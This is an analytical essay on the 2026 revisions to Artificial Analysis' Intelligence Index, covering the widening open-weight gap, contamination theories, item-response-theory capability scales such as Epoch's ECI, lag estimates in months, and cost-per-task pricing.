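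GDPval-AA counted for 20% of version 4.1, more than any other test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gives the model an Elo rating of 1520 on the old version of the test. On the new version, Kimi K2.6 had a rating of 1190 in July, and GPT-5.5 had 1494. Only the 304-point gap between the two models is meaningful, because Kimi's two ratings are on different scales. If Artificial Analysis converted the new ratings with the formula it now uses for AA-Briefcase, that gap accounted for 3 of the 12 index points.

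None of the three upgraded tests kept its tasks private. Whatever doubled the gap in June, it wasn't private test sets.

The wider gap also didn't last. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put it at 57 on the index, three points behind Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 scored 1668 on the new GDPval-AA, well above GPT-5.5.

### October: from 3 points to 12

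The October revision did not change Claude Opus 5.5's score, so the gap widened only because Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 55 to 46. Artificial Analysis published enough results to trace most of that drop. The table adds the FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase scores from the DoNews report and the AA-Briefcase leaderboard.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in index points | Tasks or answers |
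|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 | Public |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | Public |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 | Private |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 | Private |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 1796 Elo | 1672 Elo | 0.9 | Private |
| Other four tests | 35% | | | about −0.5 | Mixed |
| Total | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 | |

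The last test row is a remainder. The first five tests add up to about 12.5 points, so Kimi must roughly break even across AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Omniscience combined, helped by its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Because the totals are whole numbers, the remainder could be anywhere from −1.5 to +0.5.

Artificial Analysis added or rebuilt the top four tests in the table in October. They make up half the index and account for about 11.5 points of the 12-point gap. The other half carried over with smaller changes, and the two models score almost the same on it overall. If that was also true in version 4.3.2, the other tests in that version contributed only two or three points to Opus 5.5's lead. A buyer whose work resembles the carried-over tests has little reason to care that the headline gap quadrupled.

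Kimi's weights were not yet available when version 5 came out. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page still labelled it proprietary in October, although the launch announcement for version 5 had counted it as the best open-weight entry. Among models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, led with 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36. DeepSeek solved 13% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which accounted for nearly 7 points of its gap to Opus 5.5. On FrontierCode, DeepSeek beat Kimi with 28%.

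Moonshot then released the weights on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. The release of this existing model narrowed the gap for downloadable models by 14 points.

Model launches move the gap as much as revisions do. The best open-weight entry was 6 points behind the leader in April, 12 behind the best available model in June, 3 behind in July, 9 in September, 3 again on 23 October and 12 on 27 October. Both 3-point gaps depended on Kimi models with unreleased weights. Only the late October increase from 3 to 12 points came entirely from a revision. From April to June, the revision widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model from 6 points to 11, and a newer proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.8, added the last point. From July to September, revisions took Kimi K3 from 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 to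 6 behind, and newer proprietary models added the other 3. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65, so the gap is about 19 points if Kimi's score is still 46 after the November regrading.

### Leaked or over-practised tests

Contamination, or long practice on similar questions, may have inflated the open-weight models' scores on the old tests. New tests, especially private ones, would then have removed that advantage. Artificial Analysis says it moved to private test sets to prevent gaming, which gives some support to the general concern, though it doesn't accuse open-weight developers in particular.

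The best outside evidence for the suspicion is *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark. For each of 17 benchmarks, the team measured how long it took for an open-weight model to pass a given score after a proprietary model first did. The delay was roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. The team thinks open-weight developers fail to filter test questions out of their training data, train towards the tests, or both.

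That difference is real but may have other causes. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the team can't cleanly separate the effect of private tests from that of hard reasoning. Many of the public scores also came from the developers themselves. Private tests can also leak to proprietary developers, because testing their models means sending the questions to their servers, whereas testers can run an open-weight model with a host that promises not to keep the data. The two clearest contamination risks the team found both involved proprietary models, and would make the gap on private tests look too large.

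The index's own results are mostly evidence against the suspicion that private tasks explain why the gap widened in October. Of the four new or rebuilt tests, two are public and two are private, and each pair has 25% of the index's weight. The public pair accounts for 6.85 index points of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi, and the private pair accounts for 4.7. If Kimi had fallen behind because tasks were private, the private pair should account for more of the gap.

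This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Terminal-Bench-Science was new. Developers had had little time to train for it, and for its first few months a public test like that works much like a private one. HLE-Diamond, a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, is better evidence. Its questions had been public for a long time, so a developer who had trained on them should have benefited. Kimi's deficit there, 31 percentage points, is its largest on any of these tests. However, Anthropic's model could have been trained on the questions too.

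Open-weight models also do very well on some private tests, which doesn't fit the idea that they can only do tasks they have trained on. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, with 1543 Elo against 1574 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, Fable would win only about 54% of comparisons. In September, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on the private tasks of AutomationBench-AA, six points behind GPT-6 Astra.

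The September revisions allow a further check because they raised the share of the index with private tasks or answers from about 20% to 45%, and several models have scores from before and after. The earlier scores are from July, except for DeepSeek's, which Willison (2026) reported in August.

| Model | Weights | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | 60 | 50 | −10 |
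| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Proprietary | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | Proprietary | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | Proprietary | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max) | Open | 53 | 36 | −17 |

Kimi K3 fell as far as OpenAI's Terra and Luna, so all three ended up 3 points further behind Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, fell from above Luna to below it. Too much practice on the old tests could explain that, but so could weakness at the newly added kinds of work. Terra and Luna may also have had plenty of practice on the old tests.

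Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over GLM-5.3 grew from 11 points under the version 4.3 tests (55 to 44) to 14 under version 5 (46 to 32). This also counts against the suspicion that Kimi K3.1 Pro in particular was tuned unusually closely to the old tests, since such a model should have lost ground to its open-weight rivals when those tests were removed.

So some over-practice on public tasks is likely, and it may explain part of the gap for some models. A better test will be possible in 2027. If open-weight models then close the gap much faster on Terminal-Bench-Science than on FrontierCode, this explanation will be much more convincing.

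### Harder tests, more science and model size

Harder tests can widen the measured gap between two models even when no developer has cheated or fallen behind. Suppose one model's odds of solving a task are always three times another's. The two might score 97% and 92% on an easy test, about 63% and 37% on one of medium difficulty, and 8% and 3% on a very hard one. The gap goes from 5 points to about 26 and back to 5. Dropping saturated tests moves the index towards medium difficulty, where the gap is widest.

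Version 5 widens score differences that have nothing to do with open weights. Running Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort instead of low effort used to add 20 points to its score, and now adds 29. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference grew from 10 points to 20. Extra reasoning raises scores more on the new tests. Contamination can't explain the change, because each comparison uses the same model with the same training data.

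A stretch of that size, between one and a half and two times, would almost account for the change in GLM-5.3's gap to Opus 5.5, which grew from about 14 points to 26. It would widen Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3-point gap to only 4 to 6 points, but that gap grew to 12. The calculation is crude, though, because a small total gap can come from large leads and deficits that cancel out, as Kimi's did.

Version 5 was also harder for only some models, those that are weak at research-level science and certain kinds of coding. It left Opus 5.5 at 58 and raised GPT-6 Astra from 53 to 57, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a proprietary model, fell from 53 to 50.

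The official category weights hide how much more science there is. Science appears to have grown from 20% of the index to 25%. But Artificial Analysis also moved Humanity's Last Exam, in its new form, from science to the general category, and GDP.pdf from general to knowledge work. Sorting the version 4.3 tests into the present categories gives knowledge work 40%, general 30%, coding 20% and science only 10%. Science therefore went up two and a half times, mostly at the expense of office work, where Kimi is nearly level with the leaders. (SciCode, a coding test built from scientific problems, blurs the line. Counting it as science would put the old share at 20%.)

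Applying those older shares to the version 5 results would cut the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 12 points to between 9 and 10, depending on the four missing scores. So the change of subjects explains perhaps 2 or 3 of the 9 extra points. Stretching explains a few more, though the two estimates overlap. The rest seems to come from tasks Kimi can't do yet, such as carrying scientific research through to a result that passes every check. Most other open-weight models are far worse at this, scoring below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

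Model size seems to explain little of the wider gap. Developers of proprietary models rarely publish parameter counts, so their models can't be compared directly with open-weight ones by size, and comparisons among open-weight models offer little support for the theory. In August, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters scored 52, one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which has 1.7 trillion. If revisions lowered small models' scores more than large models', DeepSeek's score should have held up well in September, but it fell further than any other in the table.

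Size may still matter for factual knowledge. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, answered 33% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, answered 46% correctly. But Moonshot changed more than the size between those two models, and the weight of AA-Omniscience in the index didn't change in October.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest counterexample. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as Kimi K3 with further training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on nearly identical versions of the index.

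## How a continuous scale estimates progress and months of lag

GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index in January 2026, with 50 on version 4.0. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score now, with 65 on version 5, which uses harder tests. The 15-point difference reflects changes in the tests as well as in the models, so a chart joining the two scores would not show how much the frontier improved.

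Economists face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by chaining the old series to the new one. The table is an attempt to do the same with four periods of the Intelligence Index. Each row compares two models on the same version of the index, and the later model in one row is the starting point for the next.

| Version | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
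|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2: 50 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 10 |
| 4.1 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 5 |
| 4.3 | Claude Fable 5: 50 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 8 |
| 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 59 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 6 |

The gains add up to 29 points, nearly twice the apparent 15. The total depends on which model links the versions. With GPT-6 Astra in place of Claude Opus 5.5, the last two gains become 3 and 8, and the total falls to 26. Weaker models can give very different links. The September revisions took 10 points off Claude Fable 5 but 17 off DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the new tests look 7 points harder when DeepSeek links the versions than when Fable does.

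Chaining also treats a point on version 4.0 as equal to a point on version 5, which isn't guaranteed. Gaining ten points on a test that most models nearly pass may take less improvement than gaining five on a test that most of them fail.

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 on 27 October 2026 to track capability on one continuous scale. In *AI Trends*, its charts of change over time, the company describes the index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across its evaluations. The charts use each model's highest-scoring effort setting. The company still ranks current models with the Intelligence Index. The two indexes use different units, so Claude Fable 5.2's Progress Index score of 368 can't be compared directly with Intelligence Index scores.

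### Estimating difficulty and capability together

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Its basic idea is that a score depends on two things, how able the test-taker is and how hard the test is, and that enough overlapping results can separate them. Epoch AI uses this standard equation for a similar index of its own:

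expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

If the slope is 1, a model with a capability *C* of 1 should score 73% on a test of difficulty 0 and 27% on a test of difficulty 2. If the index contains only the first test, the model's average is 73%. Adding the second lowers the average to 50%, although *C* is still 1. The equation accounts for this drop through the second test's difficulty, which a plain average ignores.

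Of course, nobody knows *C* or *D* beforehand. The calculation has to work backwards from the scores, and the equation can be rearranged for that purpose. With a slope of 1:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose Model X scores 73% on an old test, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty. Model Y scores 88% on the old test and 50% on a new one. This puts Y two units above the old test and level with the new one, so the new test must be two units harder. Model Z takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above the new test and three above the old. Z is therefore two units ahead of X, even though they never took the same test.

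Model Y links the tests here, as the linking models do in the chained table. A full calculation uses every model that took more than one test and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together, which removes the arbitrary choice between Opus 5.5 and Astra. It still needs overlap between the models that took each test. If Artificial Analysis replaced every test at once and never ran an older model on the new ones, nothing would connect the old and new scores.

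The equation also describes saturation fairly well. Raising a score from 50% to 75% takes 1.1 units of capability, and so does raising it from 97% to 99%. Near the top of a test, a couple of questions with faulty answer keys can therefore look like a large advance or hide one. A test gives the most information about models that answer about half of its questions correctly.

Slopes matter for the same reason. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain 2 ln 4 / *a* points of capability, or about 2.8 divided by the slope *a*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on its scale, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and the puzzle test ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. The required gain is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply than WeirdML, but is useful over a narrower range of capability.

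A Progress Index score of 368 means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the publisher has to choose the scale's zero and the size of its units. The claim that equal distances mean equal progress also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because a different curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

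The choice of tests still affects estimates on a continuous scale. The October revision widened Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader from 3 points to 12. A continuous scale would have attributed any drop shared by all models to the difficulty of the new tests. But Kimi did worse on several of them than its earlier results would suggest, and that would lower its estimated capability. If Artificial Analysis then added five more tests of scientific research, the estimate would probably fall again.

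### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI was publishing a scale of this kind before Artificial Analysis launched its own. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single numerical scale and uses the results to forecast capabilities, estimate algorithmic progress and look for sudden accelerations. In its summary, Epoch AI disclosed that Google DeepMind researchers collaborated on the work and funded it, and described the method as an early attempt at combining benchmarks. The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch keeps updating with new data.

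The ECI draws on far more tests than the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with results for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the tests itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own reports for the other 14, most of them older. GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis has dropped as saturated, is still one of the 59 and can help place weaker and older models.

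Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting the statistical model. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch rescales the scores so that 25% becomes zero and 40% becomes 20%. It also corrects for known errors in tests. It found that 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's lower three tiers were faulty, so the best possible score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% counts as 70%. If an AI model has several results on one benchmark from different effort settings or hosts, Epoch uses the highest.

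Artificial Analysis runs its own tests under common conditions, whereas Epoch's broader set of inputs includes some results from companies that had an incentive to report their best ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking and says the internal and independent tests reduce it. The ECI also leaves out benchmarks that produce only Elo ratings, because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

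In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the equation. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian calculation produces many sets of plausible values instead of one best set. Epoch reports each model's average capability across these sets, with a range that holds the middle 90% of the values. Counting how often each of two models comes out ahead across the sets is a more informative comparison than checking whether their ranges overlap.

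In the new calculation, Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they should vary by 6 points around 90% and by 2 around 99%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Epoch then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because their values are fixed, these two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

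Under the equation, an expected score of 100% would require infinite capability, so Epoch replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 11 ECI points higher than 99% does. The model's other scores limit the estimate, so the actual effect should be much smaller. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this problem within weeks of the change, and it is an awkward weakness in a scale meant to remain useful after individual tests saturate.

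### Counting the months

Gaps in points are hard to interpret, so people often convert them into time. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and look back to the first proprietary model that reached it:

lag = date of the open-weight model − date of the first proprietary model with at least the same score

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index to estimate the lag as of 3 December. He dates open-weight models from the day their weights became public and considers only proprietary models that the public could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 was the first proprietary model to reach, on 1 September. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. Because a model's score stays fixed as time passes, the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

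The lag would be shorter for a company willing to use Moonshot's own service, because Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1. If a company insisted on American open-weight models, the lag would be much longer. The best of these, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

Raschka's older examples of lag range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Those periods begin on the days OpenAI launched GPT-4o and o1-preview, respectively. The lag is always measured from a particular model's launch, and a small change in score can change which model that is.

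On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored 57, compared with 55 for GPT-5.5 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. The first proprietary model to score at least as high as Kimi K3 was Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 and came out on 9 June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, so the lag was only about five weeks. If Kimi K3 had scored two points less, it would have matched GPT-5.5, available since late April, and the lag would have been nearer three months. A different set of equally good tasks could easily change a score by two points.

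Raschka estimates Kimi K3's lag at 95 days. He used a different scale and counted from the release of the weights, and both choices could have increased his estimate.

Despite this instability, looking back has an advantage over subtracting scores because it uses only the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing parts of the scale doesn't change the answer. Someone who distrusts the assumed curve behind the Progress Index can still accept that Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level first, but the order does depend on the tests.

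Averaging the lag over time smooths out its jumps. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the proprietary frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The four-month average is consistent with Raschka's 64 days, which is the lag at release. If the next open-weight leader arrived 120 days after Kimi's weights, Kimi's lag would have grown from 64 to 184 days, averaging 124 days, or about four months.

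Epoch AI's two estimates of the open-weight gap, four months and 8 ECI points, are hard to reconcile. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points equals about seven months. The difference may be partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big launch, an open-weight model can be many points behind the new leader and still match a model only a few months old. The rate of 14 points a year is also an average over a long period. Whatever the cause, dividing a gap in points by the long-run trend gives a noticeably longer lag than comparing release dates.

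Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag without relying on a composite score. It uses data from METR, an AI evaluation group that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to open and closed models and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could.

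The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length, so the 5-point gap Mozilla counted on 1 September would predict a task-length ratio of about 2. But METR's task lengths are one of the ECI's 59 inputs, so the agreement is not completely independent.

Mozilla's fit also showed open models doubling their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is a bold forecast. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, above what the earlier trend predicted.

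The lag also depends on the kind of work. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate cybersecurity scale, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its score matched the closed frontier's from 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Source | Scale | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index v1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days |
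| Raschka | Progress Index v1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Progress Index v1 | Amazon Ergo on 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR task lengths | Fitted trends, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

For general capability, three to four months is a fair short estimate of how far the best open-weight models lag, but it may be too low. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The WeirdML team's estimate on private tests was 8 to 10 months. All of these figures count from the public release of proprietary models. Developers may have had equally capable models for some time before releasing them, so the lag between what laboratories can build could be longer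 or shorter.

A lag figure like 93 days is less precise than it looks. In one table, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, that range covers nearly three months of progress, and a lag depends on the scores of two models, both of which are uncertain.

### Whether one number can describe capability

Both scales assume that a single number can describe how capable a model is. In the equation, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Different slopes can make its lead larger on one benchmark than on another, but they can't reverse it. If two models swap order from one benchmark to another, the swap counts as noise on a single scale.

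Some reversals are surely noise. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, but that test has only 66 tasks, so a lead of a few points could be luck. Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science by margins much too large to dismiss as luck. Since the two models are about level on the other half of the index, a buyer who knew only their overall capabilities would predict their results on both halves poorly.

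Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows such differences by re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general calculation. A model with a maths score of 170 does as well on maths tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

GPT-6 Astra has exactly that maths score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these results:

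| Model | General | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra leads by 2 points on the general score and trails by 3 in software engineering. Its maths and software scores are 6 points apart, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's long-run rate. This gap within one model is at least as large as the average lag between open-weight and proprietary models. The field scores are based on fewer tests than the general score, so they are noisier, but a software company choosing between these two models would still do better to compare their software scores than their general ones.

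The obvious remedy is to give each model several capabilities. Multidimensional item response theory does this by giving each test a separate slope for each ability. With two abilities, the equation becomes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)))

Here *d* sets the overall difficulty. For example, one model might have abilities of 2 in maths and 0 in coding, and another 0 in maths and 2 in coding. Both take a pure maths test and a pure coding test, each with a slope of 1 on the ability it tests and a difficulty of 1. The first model should score 73% on maths and 27% on coding, and the second the reverse. Because both average 50%, a single scale would rate them as equal and predict 50% on each test, missing all four results by 23 percentage points.

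Adding more abilities to the statistical model will always fit the existing scores at least as well, because it gives the model more parameters to adjust. With enough of them, it could fit all the noise in the data. A fairer test is to hide some results, fit the model to the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. This takes a lot of data, preferably from individual questions as well as whole benchmarks. The WILD dataset was built for this purpose, with responses from 65 AI models to 109,564 questions across 163 tasks. Researchers have used it to test a modified multidimensional model on tasks not used to fit it.

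Estimating several abilities for each model, instead of one, would make forecasts for a particular job more useful, but it would not produce the single ranking that most readers want. The abilities would also be hard to interpret, because a calculation might find that two groups of tests behave differently without showing whether the cause is reasoning, tool use, or one developer's training methods.

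A single number works reasonably well for comparing models released years apart. OpenAI's o1-mini had an ECI of about 137 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 174. A 6-point difference between maths and software scores is small compared with that gap of about 37 points, but it is often larger than the gap between first and second place among models released in the same season.

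## How the index plots performance against cost

The leading models differ far more in cost than in score. At the launch of version 5 in October 2026, the top three models were within three points of each other, but a task cost $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5, $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra and $1.27 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis plots score and cost together on a chart that many buyers look at before the ranking.

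### Reading the chart

The chart plots Intelligence Index score on the vertical axis and cost per task on the horizontal axis. Cost per task is the average model-usage cost of one Intelligence Index task. Its axis is logarithmic, so going from $0.10 to $1 takes up as much room as going from $1 to $10. On a linear scale, the cheap models would overlap at the left edge, but the logarithmic scale also makes large cost differences look small. For a firm with 10,000 tasks a month, going from $0.10 to $1 per task adds $9,000 to the monthly bill, while going from $1 to $10 adds $90,000.

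A green box labelled "Most attractive quadrant" covers the upper left of the chart, where scores are high and costs are low. The box is only a visual aid, and someone with a few very hard problems may do better with an expensive model well to the right of it.

The dotted "Pareto line" is more informative. It joins the models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model is both cheaper and at least as high-scoring. In October the frontier included Opus 5.5, Astra and Sol, since the lower-scoring models among them also cost less. Claude Fable 5.1 was not on it because, at $13.04 per task, it cost more than Opus 5.5 and scored lower.

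Models can drop off the frontier within weeks. In November, Artificial Analysis gave the new GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 at roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. That removed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from the frontier. Most of the models left on it were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. In July, an open-weight model from DeepSeek was the only model at the far left of the chart. Willison said it scored 50 for about $0.028 a task, while models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much.

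A small difference in score can decide whether a model is on the frontier. Opus 5.5 was on it in October because it scored one point more than Astra, a lead that could easily have been due to chance. If the two had tied, Opus 5.5 would have been off the frontier because Astra was cheaper. The frontier also depends on which models are plotted. The chart on the page for Claude Fable 5.2 shows 27 of the 734 models Artificial Analysis lists, so a buyer considering a less common model should add it to the chart before drawing conclusions.

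### Price per token, blended price and cost per task

Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input, the text the model reads, and $50 per million tokens of output, which includes its reasoning as well as its answer. Prices per token are hard to compare across developers because each developer splits text into tokens differently. A model with a 20% lower price per token would still cost 4% more if it split the same document into 30% more tokens.

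A third price, for cached input, matters a great deal in agentic work. A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. If an agent works for 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and 100,000 on the last. In total it reads 5.05 million tokens, though the conversation is only 100,000 tokens long.

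Providers can cache (store) the part of the conversation they have already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 90% less for these repeated tokens and 25% more for new tokens that it stores, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The input in the example would cost $50.50 at full price. With caching, the 100,000 new tokens cost $1.25 and the 4.95 million repeated ones cost $4.95, for a total of $6.20.

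Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* combines the three prices into a blended price, assuming a fixed 7:2:1 ratio of cached input, fresh input and output:

blended price = 0.7 × cached input price + 0.2 × input price + 0.1 × output price

For GPT-6 Astra this gives 0.7 × $1 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50, or $7.70 per million tokens.

The fixed ratio lets readers compare price lists, but agents use tokens in quite different proportions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an experiment with Kimi K3 on coding tasks, found that cached input made up 90% of the tokens at low effort and 94% at maximum effort. Output was about 3% of the tokens but half of the spending. The study's figures imply prices per million tokens of about $3 for fresh input and $0.30 for cached input, and Kimi's output price is $15. In the 7:2:1 ratio, those prices blend to $2.31. In the proportions the agents actually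 used, a million tokens cost about $1.01 at low effort and $0.75 at maximum effort, so the blended price was two to three times too high for this kind of work.

An error of that size wouldn't matter much if it were the same for every model. The bigger problem is that a blended price doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. The table compares two leading models at maximum effort, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* and the corresponding page for Fable 5.2. Fable's cached and blended prices follow from its list prices and 98% cache discount.

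| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $10 | $8 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.16 |
| Output, per million tokens | $50 | $40 |
| Blended price | $7.70 | $5.71 |
| Output tokens used on the whole index | 54.3 million | 275 million |
| Cost per task | $6.24 | $26.54 |

Fable 5.2 has a lower price per token than the other model on every price list, but it costs more than four times as much per task. It produces five times as many output tokens and probably takes more turns, which means reprocessing more input. A buyer who compared only the price per token would wrongly expect Fable 5.2 to cost less.

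### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

For each test, the company adds up the cost of fresh input, cached input, cache storage, reasoning and answers. It divides that by the number of tasks in the test, then takes a weighted average across the nine tests, with the same weights as in the index itself:

cost per task = w₁ × (C₁ / n₁) + w₂ × (C₂ / n₂) + … + w₉ × (C₉ / n₉)

Here *C* is the total cost of a test, *n* its number of tasks and *w* its weight. A test with a 15% weight in the score therefore has a 15% weight in the cost figure.

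When Artificial Analysis introduced the measure in June, it described a different method, which divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks and so gave every task the same influence. The two methods give very different results because AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond supply 4,000 of version 5's 5,156 tasks but only a quarter of its weight. If each of those 4,000 questions cost 5 cents and each of the other tasks cost $5, the June method would give an average of $1.16 and the current one would give $3.76.

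Artificial Analysis changed both its tests and its arithmetic between June, when it reported a cost of $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8, and October, when it reported $10.04 for Opus 5.5. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's models became more than five times as expensive to use. New tests can also change relative costs. GPT-6 Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.3 in September, and 48% as much on version 5 in October.

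The share of input that comes from the cache depends partly on the provider's systems and can vary from day to day. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the token counts from its tests with live measurements of each model's typical cache rate, rather than using the cache rate from the test run, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. As a result, a model's cost per task can change even if its list price and score stay the same.

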